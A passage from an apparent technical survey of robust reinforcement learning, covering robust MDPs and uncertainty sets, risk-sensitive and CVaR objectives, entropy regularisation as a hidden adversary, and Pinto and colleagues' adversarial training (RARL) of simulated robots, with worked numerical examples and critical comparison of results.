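Lee and Lee trained each method with ten random seeds on two simulated arms, one reaching for a target and one pushing an object to a goal. On the reaching task, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the method of Pinto and colleagues, did about as well as the ratio-based method. On the pushing task, the ratio-based method had the lowest average cost, varied least between runs, and was the most robust to changes in the joints' damping and motor strength. Lee and Lee's version of RARL ran for 100,000 steps on deep deterministic policy gradient, the algorithm underlying their own method. It put a hard limit on the disturbance but no penalty on using it.

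## How can the worst case be computed without training an opponent?

A separate line of work, from operations research, computes the worst case without a second learner like Morimoto and Doya's disturber. It uses a robust Markov decision process (robust MDP), which differs from an ordinary one in that it specifies only a set of possible values for the transition probabilities. Each time the agent updates its value estimates, it finds the worst probabilities in that set by solving a small minimisation problem.

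### A minimum inside the Bellman equation

*Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) adapted policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, to find the policy with the best worst case. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) described the unknown probabilities by linear inequalities, which can express statements such as "the robot falls on between 5% and 20% of fast steps". *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) gave the theory its present form.

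Let U(s, a) be the uncertainty set for action a in state s, meaning all the next-state distributions P that the designer considers possible. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a, min over P in U(s, a), of [ r + β Σ P(s′)V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. If U(s, a) contains only the nominal distribution, the minimum has no effect and the ordinary equation for the best policy remains.

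Suppose a robot earns 2 per step with a fast gait and 1 with a slow one, a fall ends the episode, and β = 0.9. In the nominal model the robot falls on 5% of fast steps and 1% of slow ones, but the true rates may be as high as 20% and 2%. The value V of a gait that earns r per step and falls with probability p satisfies V = r + 0.9(1 − p)V, so V = r/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)).

| Gait | Value at the nominal fall rate | Value at the worst fall rate |
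|---|---|---|
| Fast | 13.8 | 7.1 |
| Slow | 9.2 | 8.5 |

The ordinary agent chooses the fast gait, while the robust agent chooses the slow one. The worst case is clearly the highest fall rate, so there was no need to train an adversary to find it.

Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side. This converges because the right-hand side is a contraction, which means that if two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their replacements differ by at most βd. For a fixed action and distribution P, the two results differ by β times an average of differences no larger than d. Minimising over P and maximising over a preserve this bound, because if each number in one list is within βd of its counterpart in another, the two lists' minimums are also within βd of each other, and so are their maximums. The iteration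 therefore converges to the same solution from any starting guess. For the robot, starting from zero, the fast gait has the higher value in the first seven rounds. From the eighth round on, the slow gait has the higher value, and the remaining error is multiplied by 0.882 each round.

### From data to an uncertainty set

A designer who has only records of past transitions needs a way to turn them into a set. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, advise against separate intervals for each probability, which can represent statistical error poorly and make the policy very conservative. They and Iyengar used the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence,

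KL(P‖P̂) = Σ P(s′) ln( P(s′)/P̂(s′) )

which is zero if P equals the estimate P̂ and grows as they move apart. The uncertainty set contains every P with KL(P‖P̂) ≤ t. For n observed transitions and a chosen level of confidence, t is the matching quantile of a chi-square distribution divided by 2n. If the robot stayed up on 90 of 100 fast steps, the 95% set reaches down to a success rate of about 0.84. With 900 successes in 1,000 it stops at about 0.88.

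With thousands of possible next states, the minimum over P looks expensive. Iyengar reduced it to a search over a single number θ:

min over P of E_P[V] = max over θ > 0 of [ −(1/θ) ln E_P̂[exp(−θV)] − t/θ ]

Bisection finds the best θ quickly. Multiplying each nominal probability by exp(−θV(s′)) and rescaling the results to sum to 1 then gives the worst distribution, which puts more weight on low-value next states.

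Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost", since the number of operations grows only by a logarithmic factor. Iyengar's timings were less favourable. For randomly generated problems with ten actions per state and a simpler set based on squared distances, robust value iteration took 5.4 seconds with 400 states, while the ordinary method took 3.8. With 2,000 states, the times were 650 and 136 seconds, although both methods needed about the same number of rounds. Iyengar called these results preliminary and the code unoptimised.

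Ordinary MDPs can also be solved by linear programming, which takes polynomial time according to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*. The robust version of that program is not convex. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) report in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that researchers have since found a convex formulation, but its coefficients are exponentially large, so in practice people still use iterative methods.

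Iyengar also measured how much robustness reduces performance, on problems where the agent must decide when to stop a random process and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one on the estimated model, but its worst case was more than 2.5 times as good. The two policies differed in only a few states. The worst-case comparison favours the robust policy, because Iyengar took the worst case over the same set that the robust policy was designed for.

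### What separate worst cases cost

The robust Bellman equation minimises separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for any other. The worst case then splits into small problems, one for each state and action, and some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. For general sets, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a fixed policy, and the best policy may have to randomise and remember the past.

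Rectangularity can make the robust value far too pessimistic. Suppose an agent passes through two states and earns 1 for each success. It succeeds with probability p in the first and 1 − p in the second, where p is unknown but lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Its expected total is 1 whatever p is. But a rectangular adversary can choose p separately in each state, so it sets p = 0.2 in the first and p = 0.8 in the second, which lowers the robust value to 0.4. An agent that maximizes the robust value would therefore accept a certain 0.6 to stay out, which is 0.4 less than it would earn on average by entering, even though p cannot take both values at once.

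Iyengar gives a subtler case, with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Under rectangularity, the two announcements are treated as if they were about balls from different urns. In the worst case for a bet on red, the first urn has no blue balls, so the chance of "not green" is 1/3. The second has no green balls, so the chance that a non-green ball is red is also 1/3. The bet then appears to win with probability 1/9, even though a third of the balls are known to be red.

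A rectangular adversary can also change its choice each time the agent returns to a state, whereas a real modelling error such as a wrong mass usually stays fixed. Iyengar proved that this freedom makes no difference to the value of a stationary policy, because the adversary's best reply is the same on every visit. An agent with a memory can benefit from learning the true probabilities when the real environment is milder than the worst case. With separate sets, however, learning cannot raise the guaranteed return, because the adversary can fix the worst distribution everywhere at the outset, and even an agent that knew those distributions could get no more than V.

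A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately in each state but links its choices for the actions within that state. Suppose one action succeeds with probability p and the other with 1 − p, with p again between 0.2 and 0.8. If the adversary can choose a different p for each action, every policy scores 0.2 in the worst case. If the same p applies to both, an agent that tosses a coin succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever p is, as in the game of bracing left or right. Optimal policies may therefore have to randomise, which makes the minimisation harder. Ho and colleagues limit the total error across the actions in each state and reduce the problem to simple projections. Their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. Action-robust MDPs, in which an adversary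 sometimes replaces the agent's action, are a special case of robust MDPs.

Coupling errors across states is more difficult. Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu proposed limiting the number of states whose probabilities may deviate from their nominal values. Suppose a route has ten steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9 nominally and 0.5 at worst, and each success gives a reward of 1. The expected total is 9 nominally and 5 if every step is at its worst. If at most two steps can deviate, the worst case is 8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 8.2. When the agent and the adversary can both see which deviations have already happened, the agent can treat the number remaining as part of the state and use the ordinary recursion. When the deviations are fixed beforehand, even finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. Mannor and colleagues later generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets, for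 which the adversary's remaining options can take at most k forms, whatever it has done before.

Another approach makes all the probabilities depend on a few unknown factors, so an error in one factor changes the probabilities in many states at once, as when a robot carries a heavier load than the model assumes. But Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the two rectangular structures are essentially the only ones for which dynamic programming works for any rewards. A designer who wants a more realistic set must usually accept a harder computation or restrict the problem in some other way.

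### Learning the worst case from experience

These methods need an explicit set of probabilities. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided that by judging a policy by the worst total cost that could occur, however unlikely. This amounts to a robust MDP in which U(s, a) contains every distribution over the next states that can follow. Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning, modifies Q-learning, which estimates the return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With rewards in place of costs, the update is

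Q(s, a) ← min( Q(s, a), r + β max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )

The estimates start high and can only fall. If an action earns 1 a million times and −100 once, the −100 determines its estimated value.

Such extreme pessimism doesn't always produce caution. The walking robot could fall on its first step with either gait, so under Heger's criterion the fast gait is worth 2 and the slow one 1. The robot therefore chooses the fast gait, even though it falls more often that way. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), called the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

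A middle option is to list a few candidate models. *Robust Q-Learning for finite ambiguity sets* (2024) modifies Q-learning to compute its targets under the worst model on the list. Computation per update grows in proportion to the number of models, so the method suits a designer who is worried about only a few specific possibilities.

When there are too many states for a table, the agent has to approximate V, and the contraction argument may fail. Each robust update shrinks the error, but fitting an approximate function to the result can enlarge it again. Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Huan Xu proved in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* (2014) that the updates converge with linear approximations if no transition is more than about 1/β times as likely in the worst case as in the data. With β = 0.95, that allows an increase of only about 5%. More recent methods use neural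 networks. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library of 17 algorithms. One of them, robust fitted Q-iteration, learns from a fixed dataset and replaces the usual target with a worst-case one.

Planning for the worst case can reduce the amount of data an agent needs. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that can sample any state and action in a simulator. When the adversary may shift up to a fraction ρ of the probability at each step, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/((1 − β)² max(1 − β, ρ)), compared with 1/(1 − β)³ for an ordinary MDP. For β = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the robust problem needs about a tenth of the data. An adversary that can send the agent to the worst state from anywhere makes good and bad states differ less, so there is less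 to estimate. If the shift is measured with a squared distance instead, the robust problem can need far more data than the ordinary one.

### Risk aversion as a worst case

An agent can also become cautious without any uncertainty set, by changing how it scores its return. As Moos and colleagues note in their review, some of these scores are mathematically equivalent to a worst case over transition probabilities. Risk-sensitive control replaces the mean of the return R with

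−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θR)]

where θ is positive. Low returns make exp(−θR) large, so they dominate the average. As θ approaches zero the score approaches the mean, and as θ grows it approaches the worst possible return, which is Heger's criterion.

The score hides a game. For any nominal distribution P over outcomes,

−(1/θ) ln E_P[exp(−θR)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + KL(Q‖P)/θ }

On the right, an adversary replaces P with another distribution Q to lower the return, and incurs a penalty of 1/θ for each unit of relative entropy.

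To prove this, write Z = E_P[exp(−θR)] and define Q* by multiplying each probability in P by exp(−θR)/Z. Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives, for any Q,

KL(Q‖Q*) = KL(Q‖P) + θE_Q[R] + ln Z

Relative entropy is never negative, so E_Q[R] + KL(Q‖P)/θ is at least −(1/θ) ln Z. The two are equal when Q = Q*, so Q* is the worst case.

Suppose R is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and θ = 0.5. The mean return is 9. Z = 0.9e^(−5) + 0.1 ≈ 0.106, so the score is −2 ln 0.106 ≈ 4.49. Under the worst-case distribution Q*, the bad outcome has probability 0.1/0.106 ≈ 0.94 and the mean return is 0.57. The adversary's penalty adds 3.92, which brings the total to the score of 4.49.

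This penalty is another form of the one in H∞ control. If P is standard Gaussian noise and the adversary shifts its mean by w, the relative entropy is ½w². With θ = 1/(2γ²), the penalty KL/θ is γ²w², the same as the penalty on the disturbance in the H∞ game. David Jacobson established the connection in 1973 for linear systems with quadratic costs. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022) show in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that, in discrete time, the controller that minimises the exponential score is also the optimal controller of the zero-sum game and keeps the H∞ norm below γ.

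Random noise changes which controller is best under the exponential score, but not under the expected cost. For the leaning body under unit noise, the best gain rises from 2.41 to 3.10 when θ = 1/8, which corresponds to γ = 2. An agent trained without an adversary therefore ends up with the same controller that the H∞ game would have produced.

When that controller is learned by trial and error, one step that is slightly too long can make its exponential score infinite. In the ordinary problem, the score rises without limit as the controller approaches instability, which steers a gradient method away. The exponential score may instead stay low right up to the limit. For the leaning body with θ = 1/8, it is 3.10 at the best gain and only 4.86 at a gain of 2.215, but it is infinite at any lower gain. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang,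 Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses this hazard and proves that certain policy-gradient methods, using only sampled trajectories, keep the score finite and converge with a finite amount of data.

The exponential also makes the gradient hard to estimate. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* therefore uses the equivalence in reverse, solving the game against an imagined adversary to find the risk-sensitive policy. Its convergence proof covers the linear-quadratic case.

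### Where the equivalence stops

The adversary in the exponential game can only change the odds of outcomes that the nominal model already allows, because the relative entropy is infinite if Q gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P. In a simulator with no randomness, a deterministic policy always produces the same return, so the exponential score equals that return and θ has no effect. The agent therefore gains no protection against a heavier torso, whereas a robust MDP can include one explicitly. If the policy is random, the adversary can also distort the agent's choice of actions, which may not be a danger the designer had in mind.

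Discounting creates a further complication. At time t the future return counts only β^t as much, while the adversary's penalty stays the same, so the agent grows less cautious as the episode goes on. With θ = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the effective θ is about 0.06 after 20 steps. To keep the level of caution constant, one can apply the score afresh at every step:

V(s) = max over a of −(1/θ) ln Σ P(s′) exp(−θ(r + βV(s′)))

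This is a robust Bellman equation that penalizes relative entropy instead of strictly limiting it. The agent can compute the worst case directly from the formula. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) studies how many simulator samples an agent needs to solve recursive problems of this kind.

Such learning needs a lot of data when returns are large, because very rare failures then matter. If success gives a return of 10 and θ = 0.5, a failure with a probability of about 1 in 150 lowers the score by 1.39. If success gives a return of 20, a failure with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 has the same effect. An agent that learns only from samples has to encounter a failure before it can account for it, so the data it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the returns.

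Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction q of outcomes, corresponds to a different limit on the adversary:

CVaR_q(R) = min of E_Q[R] over all Q that make no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as under P

The adversary does best by raising the probabilities of the worst outcomes as far as the limit allows, until they sum to 1. This leaves only the worst fraction q of outcomes. In the example with returns of 10 and 0, the worst 20% of outcomes are half failures and half successes, so their average, the CVaR, is 5.

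Subtracting a penalty for variability from the mean can also give the worst case. Iyengar showed that if the adversary must keep Σ(Q − P)²/P below t, the worst mean is the nominal mean minus √t standard deviations, provided that this doesn't require a negative probability. The table applies each score to the same example.

| Score | What the adversary may do | Probability of the bad outcome in the worst case | Result |
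|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | nothing | 0.10 | 9 |
| Mean minus half a standard deviation | keep Σ(Q − P)²/P within 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | make any outcome up to 5 times as likely | 0.50 | 5 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.5 | any change, at a penalty of 2 per unit of relative entropy | 0.94 | 4.49 |
| Heger's criterion | choose any possible outcome | 1 | 0 |

Without the condition on the second score, the formula can give a value below the worst possible return. If R is instead 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3. The formula then gives −0.5, although the return is never below 0, because it penalises the agent for the chance of a rare success.

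In CVaR, the factor 1/q limits how much the adversary can raise the probability of a whole episode, not of each step. Suppose stumbles are rare and the adversary doubles the chance of one at every step. An episode with four stumbles becomes nearly 16 times as likely, which is within the limit of 20 set by q = 0.05, but one with five becomes nearly 32 times as likely, which exceeds it. The worst case therefore depends on how much of the limit the adversary has already used, and a policy based only on the current state may not be optimal. Rajeswaran and colleagues' EPOpt applies CVaR to randomly drawn simulators, training on those where the agent does worst.

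### Regularisers that act as adversaries

Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward the agent for keeping its behaviour random, by adding αH(π) to its objective. Here H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) is the entropy of the action probabilities and α sets the size of the bonus. For n actions, this bonus has its own hidden adversary:

E_π[r] + αH(π) − α ln n = min over c of E_π[r − c]

The adversary subtracts an amount c(a) from the reward for each action a, so a negative c(a) increases the reward. It can choose any amounts for which the average of exp(c(a)/α) over the n actions is at most 1. The worst choice for the agent is c(a) = α ln(nπ(a)), which reduces the reward most for the actions the agent uses most.

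Suppose two actions each give a reward of 1, and α = 1. If the agent always uses the same action, the adversary can lower its reward by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, to 0.31. If the agent chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the adversary cannot lower its average reward at all.

Changes in the dynamics are harder to protect against this way. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), proved that an entropy objective with a suitably transformed reward gives a lower bound on the worst-case return. Maximising the bound raises the guaranteed return but need not find the most robust policy. The set of dynamics the bound covers also depends on the policy, so a designer cannot specify a range of masses or friction coefficients and rely on entropy to cover it.

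Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor (2021) connected regularisation to s-rectangular robust MDPs. In their "twice regularised" MDPs, one penalty depends on the policy and accounts for errors in the rewards, and a second also depends on the value function and accounts for errors in the transitions. If the transition probabilities for a fixed action can vary within a distance ρ of the nominal P̂, the worst-case expected value is E_P̂[V] − ρ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The agent subtracts this penalty instead of solving a minimisation, so the method takes only slightly more time than solving an ordinary MDP.

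Ho and colleagues point out that the formula is this simple because it lets the "probabilities" be negative or fail to sum to 1. Suppose two possible next states are both worth 10. Any real distribution over them has a mean of 10, whatever the errors in the probabilities. With ρ = 0.1, however, the formula gives 10 − 0.1 × √200 ≈ 8.6, so the agent guards against a loss that cannot happen. The equivalence also requires the uncertainty set to shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of states, so a problem with 10,000 states allows errors only a tenth as large as one with 100.

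## How does a learned adversary train an agent?

A simulated running robot with 17 continuous state variables has too many states and actions for anyone to write down an uncertainty set for each. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues returned to Morimoto and Doya's idea of training an opponent and applied it to robots of this size. They called their method robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL).

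### What changed after 2000

Morimoto and Doya's pendulums had two or four state variables. By 2017, deep neural networks could represent policies for bodies with many joints, and fast physics simulators such as MuJoCo could produce the experience those networks needed. TRPO, published in 2015, gave researchers a fairly reliable way to train the networks.

Pinto and colleagues adopted Morimoto and Doya's zero-sum game between a controller and nature, and the principle that both sides can learn to play it from experience, without the system's equations. They dropped the penalty on the disturbance, and with it the attenuation level γ, so the adversary in RARL can push with any force up to a fixed limit. Solving RARL's game would guarantee a minimum return under any pushes within that limit, but it would not bound the ratio of error to disturbance energy.

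### Why the adversary has to learn

Pinto and colleagues represent all the ways in which reality may differ from a simulator as extra forces, and train the agent to withstand them. A designer who worries about ice could instead train the agent on ice as well as on carpet, much as EPOpt varies its simulators, but Pinto and colleagues object that nobody can list every such difference.

Random forces rarely produce the hard cases, although they would be the simplest choice. Suppose a push of fixed size hits the leaning body at every step, from a random side. The chance that ten pushes in a row all go the way the body is leaning is 1 in 1,024. For a robot with six force components, each with one harmful direction, the chance that all six are harmful for ten steps in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁸. A learning adversary can find such a sequence gradually, because any push that slightly lowers the agent's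 return becomes more likely, and the adversary can build on it.

A fixed adversary has a different flaw, which is that the agent can learn its pattern of disturbances. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while a wind always blows from the north. The robot learns to push against the wind, and when the wind stops, it still pushes and may lose its balance. RARL keeps retraining the adversary, so once the agent can cancel one pattern of pushes, the adversary can switch to another.

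Pinto and colleagues compare this to hard-example mining in computer vision, where a researcher trains an image detector, collects the pictures it gets wrong, and trains it further on those. The detector improves faster than it would on randomly chosen pictures, most of which it already handles. The adversary in RARL produces new hard examples as the agent improves, rather than selecting them from an existing pool.

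Three of the four researchers had already tried this on a real robot in *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016). They trained one network to choose where and at what angle a robot arm should grasp an object. A second network, the adversary, then picked whichever of 15 ways of shaking the arm seemed most likely to dislodge the object. In a later stage, the robot's other arm tried to snatch the object away, with 36 grips to choose from. A grasp that lifted the object had a training target of 1 − αp instead of 1, where p was the adversary's estimated chance of breaking the grasp and α was a weight. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.8, for example, the target would be 0.6. Because grasps that were easier to break had lower targets, the first network learned to prefer firmer ones.

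Pinto, Davidson and Gupta tested each version on ten new objects, with ten tries per object. At full gripping force, success rose from 68% without an adversary to 82% with one. At a fifth of that force it rose from 47% to 65%, even though the adversarial version had trained on about 11,000 additional grasps and the ordinary one on 16,000. They put more weight on an earlier stage, where 6,000 adversarial examples gave 52%, but with 100 tries each, the gap between 52% and 47% could easily be chance. The final gap is harder to attribute to chance. The gains also varied by object. At full force, success with a plush toy rose from 2 tries in 10 to 6, while success with a hand tool fell from 10 to 6. Pinto's doctoral thesis, *Data Centric Robot Learning* (2019), presents adversaries as a way to make better use of scarce robot data.

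### The algorithm, step by step

RARL trains the two policies in turns:

1. Give the agent's network and the adversary's network random initial weights.
2. Run a batch of episodes in which both policies act. At each step, record the state, both actions, the agent's reward r and the adversary's reward −r.
3. Pass the states, the agent's actions and the rewards r to TRPO, which changes the agent's weights so as to raise its return. Leave the adversary's weights alone.
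4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, N_μ.
5. Freeze the agent and run new episodes. Pass the states, the adversary's actions and the rewards −r to TRPO, which now changes the adversary's weights. Do this N_ν times.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after N_iter rounds.

Step 3 leaves out the adversary's actions because the agent doesn't need them. While the adversary's policy ν stays fixed, its pushes are just part of how the environment behaves. If b stands for the adversary's action, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with transition probabilities

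p_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ ν(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over b (for continuous forces it becomes an integral). TRPO can therefore train the agent without any modification, and the same holds for the adversary while the agent stays fixed. Each side needs new episodes when its turn comes, because the old ones show how the environment behaved under an opponent that has since changed.

Earlier methods for Markov games found the equilibrium at every update by solving a separate game at each recorded state. If each of six torques and six force components had ten levels, the payoff matrix for one of these games would have 10¹² entries. Pinto and colleagues avoid this by using TRPO. It needs only an estimate of each action's advantage, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average from that state.

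The one-step problem that illustrated minimax dynamic programming can also show how the agent and adversary train in turns. The state is again 1, and the agent's reward is −u² − (1 + u + w)². This time the adversary has no penalty and can choose any push w between −0.5 and 0.5. For simplicity, each side moves straight to its best reply, although TRPO would approach it in small steps.

| Turn | Agent's action u | Push w | Agent's reward |
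|---|---|---|---|
| Agent learns, no push yet | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Adversary learns | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| Agent learns | −0.75 | 0.5 | −1.125 |
| Adversary learns | −0.75 | 0.5 | −1.125 |

On its second turn, the adversary can't find a worse push, so the agent and adversary are at a saddle point. The trained agent loses at most 1.125, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary agent. Without a push, the trained agent loses 0.625, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary agent.

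Training the agent and the adversary in turns doesn't always lead to a saddle point. If the state starts at 0, the agent's best reply to a push of 0.5 is u = −0.25. The adversary then does better with a push of −0.5, the agent replies with u = 0.25, and the two keep switching sides. The agent's best policy is to do nothing, but it can learn this only from an adversary that pushes from either side at random. This is the north wind problem again, and it is one reason adversarial training can fail to converge.

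### Where the adversary pushes, and how hard

The designer has to decide what the adversary can do. One option is to let it move the same joints as the agent, which Pinto and colleagues compare to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They preferred to use their knowledge of the robot and have the adversary apply forces to its weak points, such as the feet of a walking robot. Because the adversary exists only in simulation, it could also do things no real opponent can, such as suddenly changing the friction or the robot's mass, but in the experiments it only applied forces.

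Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL's carefully chosen contact points may explain why Pinto and colleagues found a more consistent benefit from the adversary. In their own experiments, for which Pinto helped them reproduce the method, a single adversary added its output to the agent's joint commands, at up to a quarter of the agent's own limit. In tests with changed mass and friction, the hopper averaged a return of 1,094 after this training and 1,182 after training with no adversary. In tests that changed friction on separate parts of the body, it averaged 913 after training with the adversary and 472 after training without one.

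The limit on the adversary's force sets how pessimistic the training is. Pinto and colleagues start from CVaR, the objective that EPOpt uses. EPOpt has to select the worst fraction of outcomes from many simulated models. RARL's adversary produces bad outcomes directly by lowering the return, so the designer chooses a maximum force instead of a fraction. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and a higher limit corresponds to a smaller and worse fraction. This correspondence is loose because CVaR refers to a probability distribution over models, which RARL never specifies, so a designer can't calculate which fraction a given force corresponds to. In Pinto's released code, the limit is a single setting, and the example for a pendulum on a cart uses 6.

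If the limit on the adversary's force is too high, the agent has nothing to learn. Suppose the agent's correction to the leaning body can't exceed 1 and the adversary's push can't exceed W. When the body leans by x and both sides use full force, dx/dt = x + W − 1, so the agent can recover only from leans smaller than 1 − W. At W = 0.3 it can recover from leans smaller than 0.7, but at W = 1 it can't recover from any lean, however good its policy. All its actions then end in a fall and earn about the same return, so TRPO has no better action to reinforce.

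In *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Jia and Choset (2019) set the limit by hand so that the agent met real resistance but could still do the task as well as before. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls RARL a dominant approach, but reports that an unrestrained adversary still repeatedly drives the agent into states where it learns little and from which it can't recover.

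### Does the agent do better when nothing disturbs it?

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with TRPO alone on five simulated MuJoCo tasks, and the published version of their paper added a sixth, a four-legged robot called Ant. Every policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training ran for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. Because results can vary greatly between training runs, they trained 50 policies per task, each from a different random seed.

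The table gives the return of the best policy from each method, with no adversary present during the test.

| Task | State variables | Where the adversary pushed in training | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | 4 | centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 17 | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Walker2D (two-legged walker) | 17 | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
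| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Swimmer (three links in fluid) | 8 | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 | all four feet | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 |

Pinto and colleagues claim that RARL outperforms the baseline even when no adversary is present. RARL's best policy beat the baseline's best on only three of the six tasks, by 8% on Walker2D, 7% on HalfCheetah and 3% on Ant. It was about 1% worse on Hopper and Swimmer, and the pendulum scores were identical.

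The general claim is based on averages over the 50 seeds. RARL had the higher average on all four tasks with plotted learning curves (HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2D), and its runs on Hopper also varied much less. An average can rise without any improvement in the best policy if fewer runs fail. For example, if every Hopper run ended with a return of either 3,600 or 1,000, the average would be 2,300 with 25 successes out of 50 and 3,080 with 40, but the best policy would score 3,600 in both cases.

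RARL's advantage on Hopper and Swimmer is that training works more often. This matters to someone who can train only a few policies, since Pinto and colleagues note that on hard tasks such as Walker2D only a small fraction of runs produces a stable walk. Someone who can train 50 policies and keep the best one gains nothing from RARL on Hopper and Swimmer.

Gu and colleagues suggest that an adversary makes undisturbed training more reliable by taking the agent into harsh states that it would not otherwise explore. Random pushes would also take the agent into new states, but Gu and colleagues did not train an agent with random pushes for comparison, and neither did Pinto and colleagues or, in 2000, Morimoto and Doya. Their results therefore can't separate the benefit of a learned adversary from the benefit of being pushed at all.

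Counting training in iterations also makes the comparison with TRPO harder to judge. Each round of RARL includes N_μ updates of the agent and N_ν updates of the adversary, all on new episodes, and Pinto and colleagues don't give either number. If both are 1 and the batches are the same size, RARL uses twice as much simulation as TRPO for the same number of agent updates. If N_μ is larger and an iteration means a full round, the RARL agent also gets more updates than the TRPO agent. Gu and colleagues later trained the agent and adversary on the same episodes, which halves the number of episodes needed.

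### Tests with new adversaries and changed physics

To test the agents under attack, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. This is a stricter test than reusing the old adversary, because the new one can learn to exploit weaknesses in the finished policy. The RARL agents kept more of their return than the baseline agents. In experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues, though, an agent trained with a single adversary did well against that adversary but far worse against those from other training runs.

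Even so, the test favours RARL. Only the RARL agents had trained against the kind of pushes the new adversary applies, and Pinto and colleagues give this as the reason RARL did better. The test also does not establish the worst case, because a new adversary may fail to find the most harmful pushes.

Ogunmolu, Gans and Summers (2017), in *Minimax Iterative Dynamic Game*, also optimise an adversary against a fixed policy, but they repeat this while lowering the penalty on the adversary's effort. This gives a curve of performance against adversary strength, which shows a designer how strong a disturbance the policy tolerates. The curve is more informative than a test at a single strength, which gives only one point on it.

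In the more important test of RARL's premise, Pinto and colleagues removed the adversary and changed the robot's physics. If modelling errors act like extra forces, practice against forces should also help with these changes. They trained every agent at the standard mass and friction, then varied both. HalfCheetah's torso had a mass of 6.36 in training and from about 3 to 8 in the tests. The RARL agents kept a higher return than the baseline as the mass changed, and the baseline's performance fell sharply when the friction changed. When mass and friction changed together, RARL did better for most combinations on both robots tested, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Pinto and colleagues left Swimmer out of these tests because such changes hardly affect it, and left Ant out of the mass test for the same reason.

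This is the best evidence in the paper, because the RARL agents had not trained on the changed physics either. But the baseline agent was trained in a single fixed simulator, and the hopper experiments in EPOpt had already shown how fragile such agents are. An agent trained on a range of masses and friction coefficients would have been a harder baseline to beat. Pinto and colleagues cite EPOpt but don't compare RARL with it, so their results show that training with an adversary is better than training in one fixed simulator, but not whether it is better than training in varied ones. The method is still in use, and Chen and colleagues include it in their 2026 library as a method for handling changes in dynamics.

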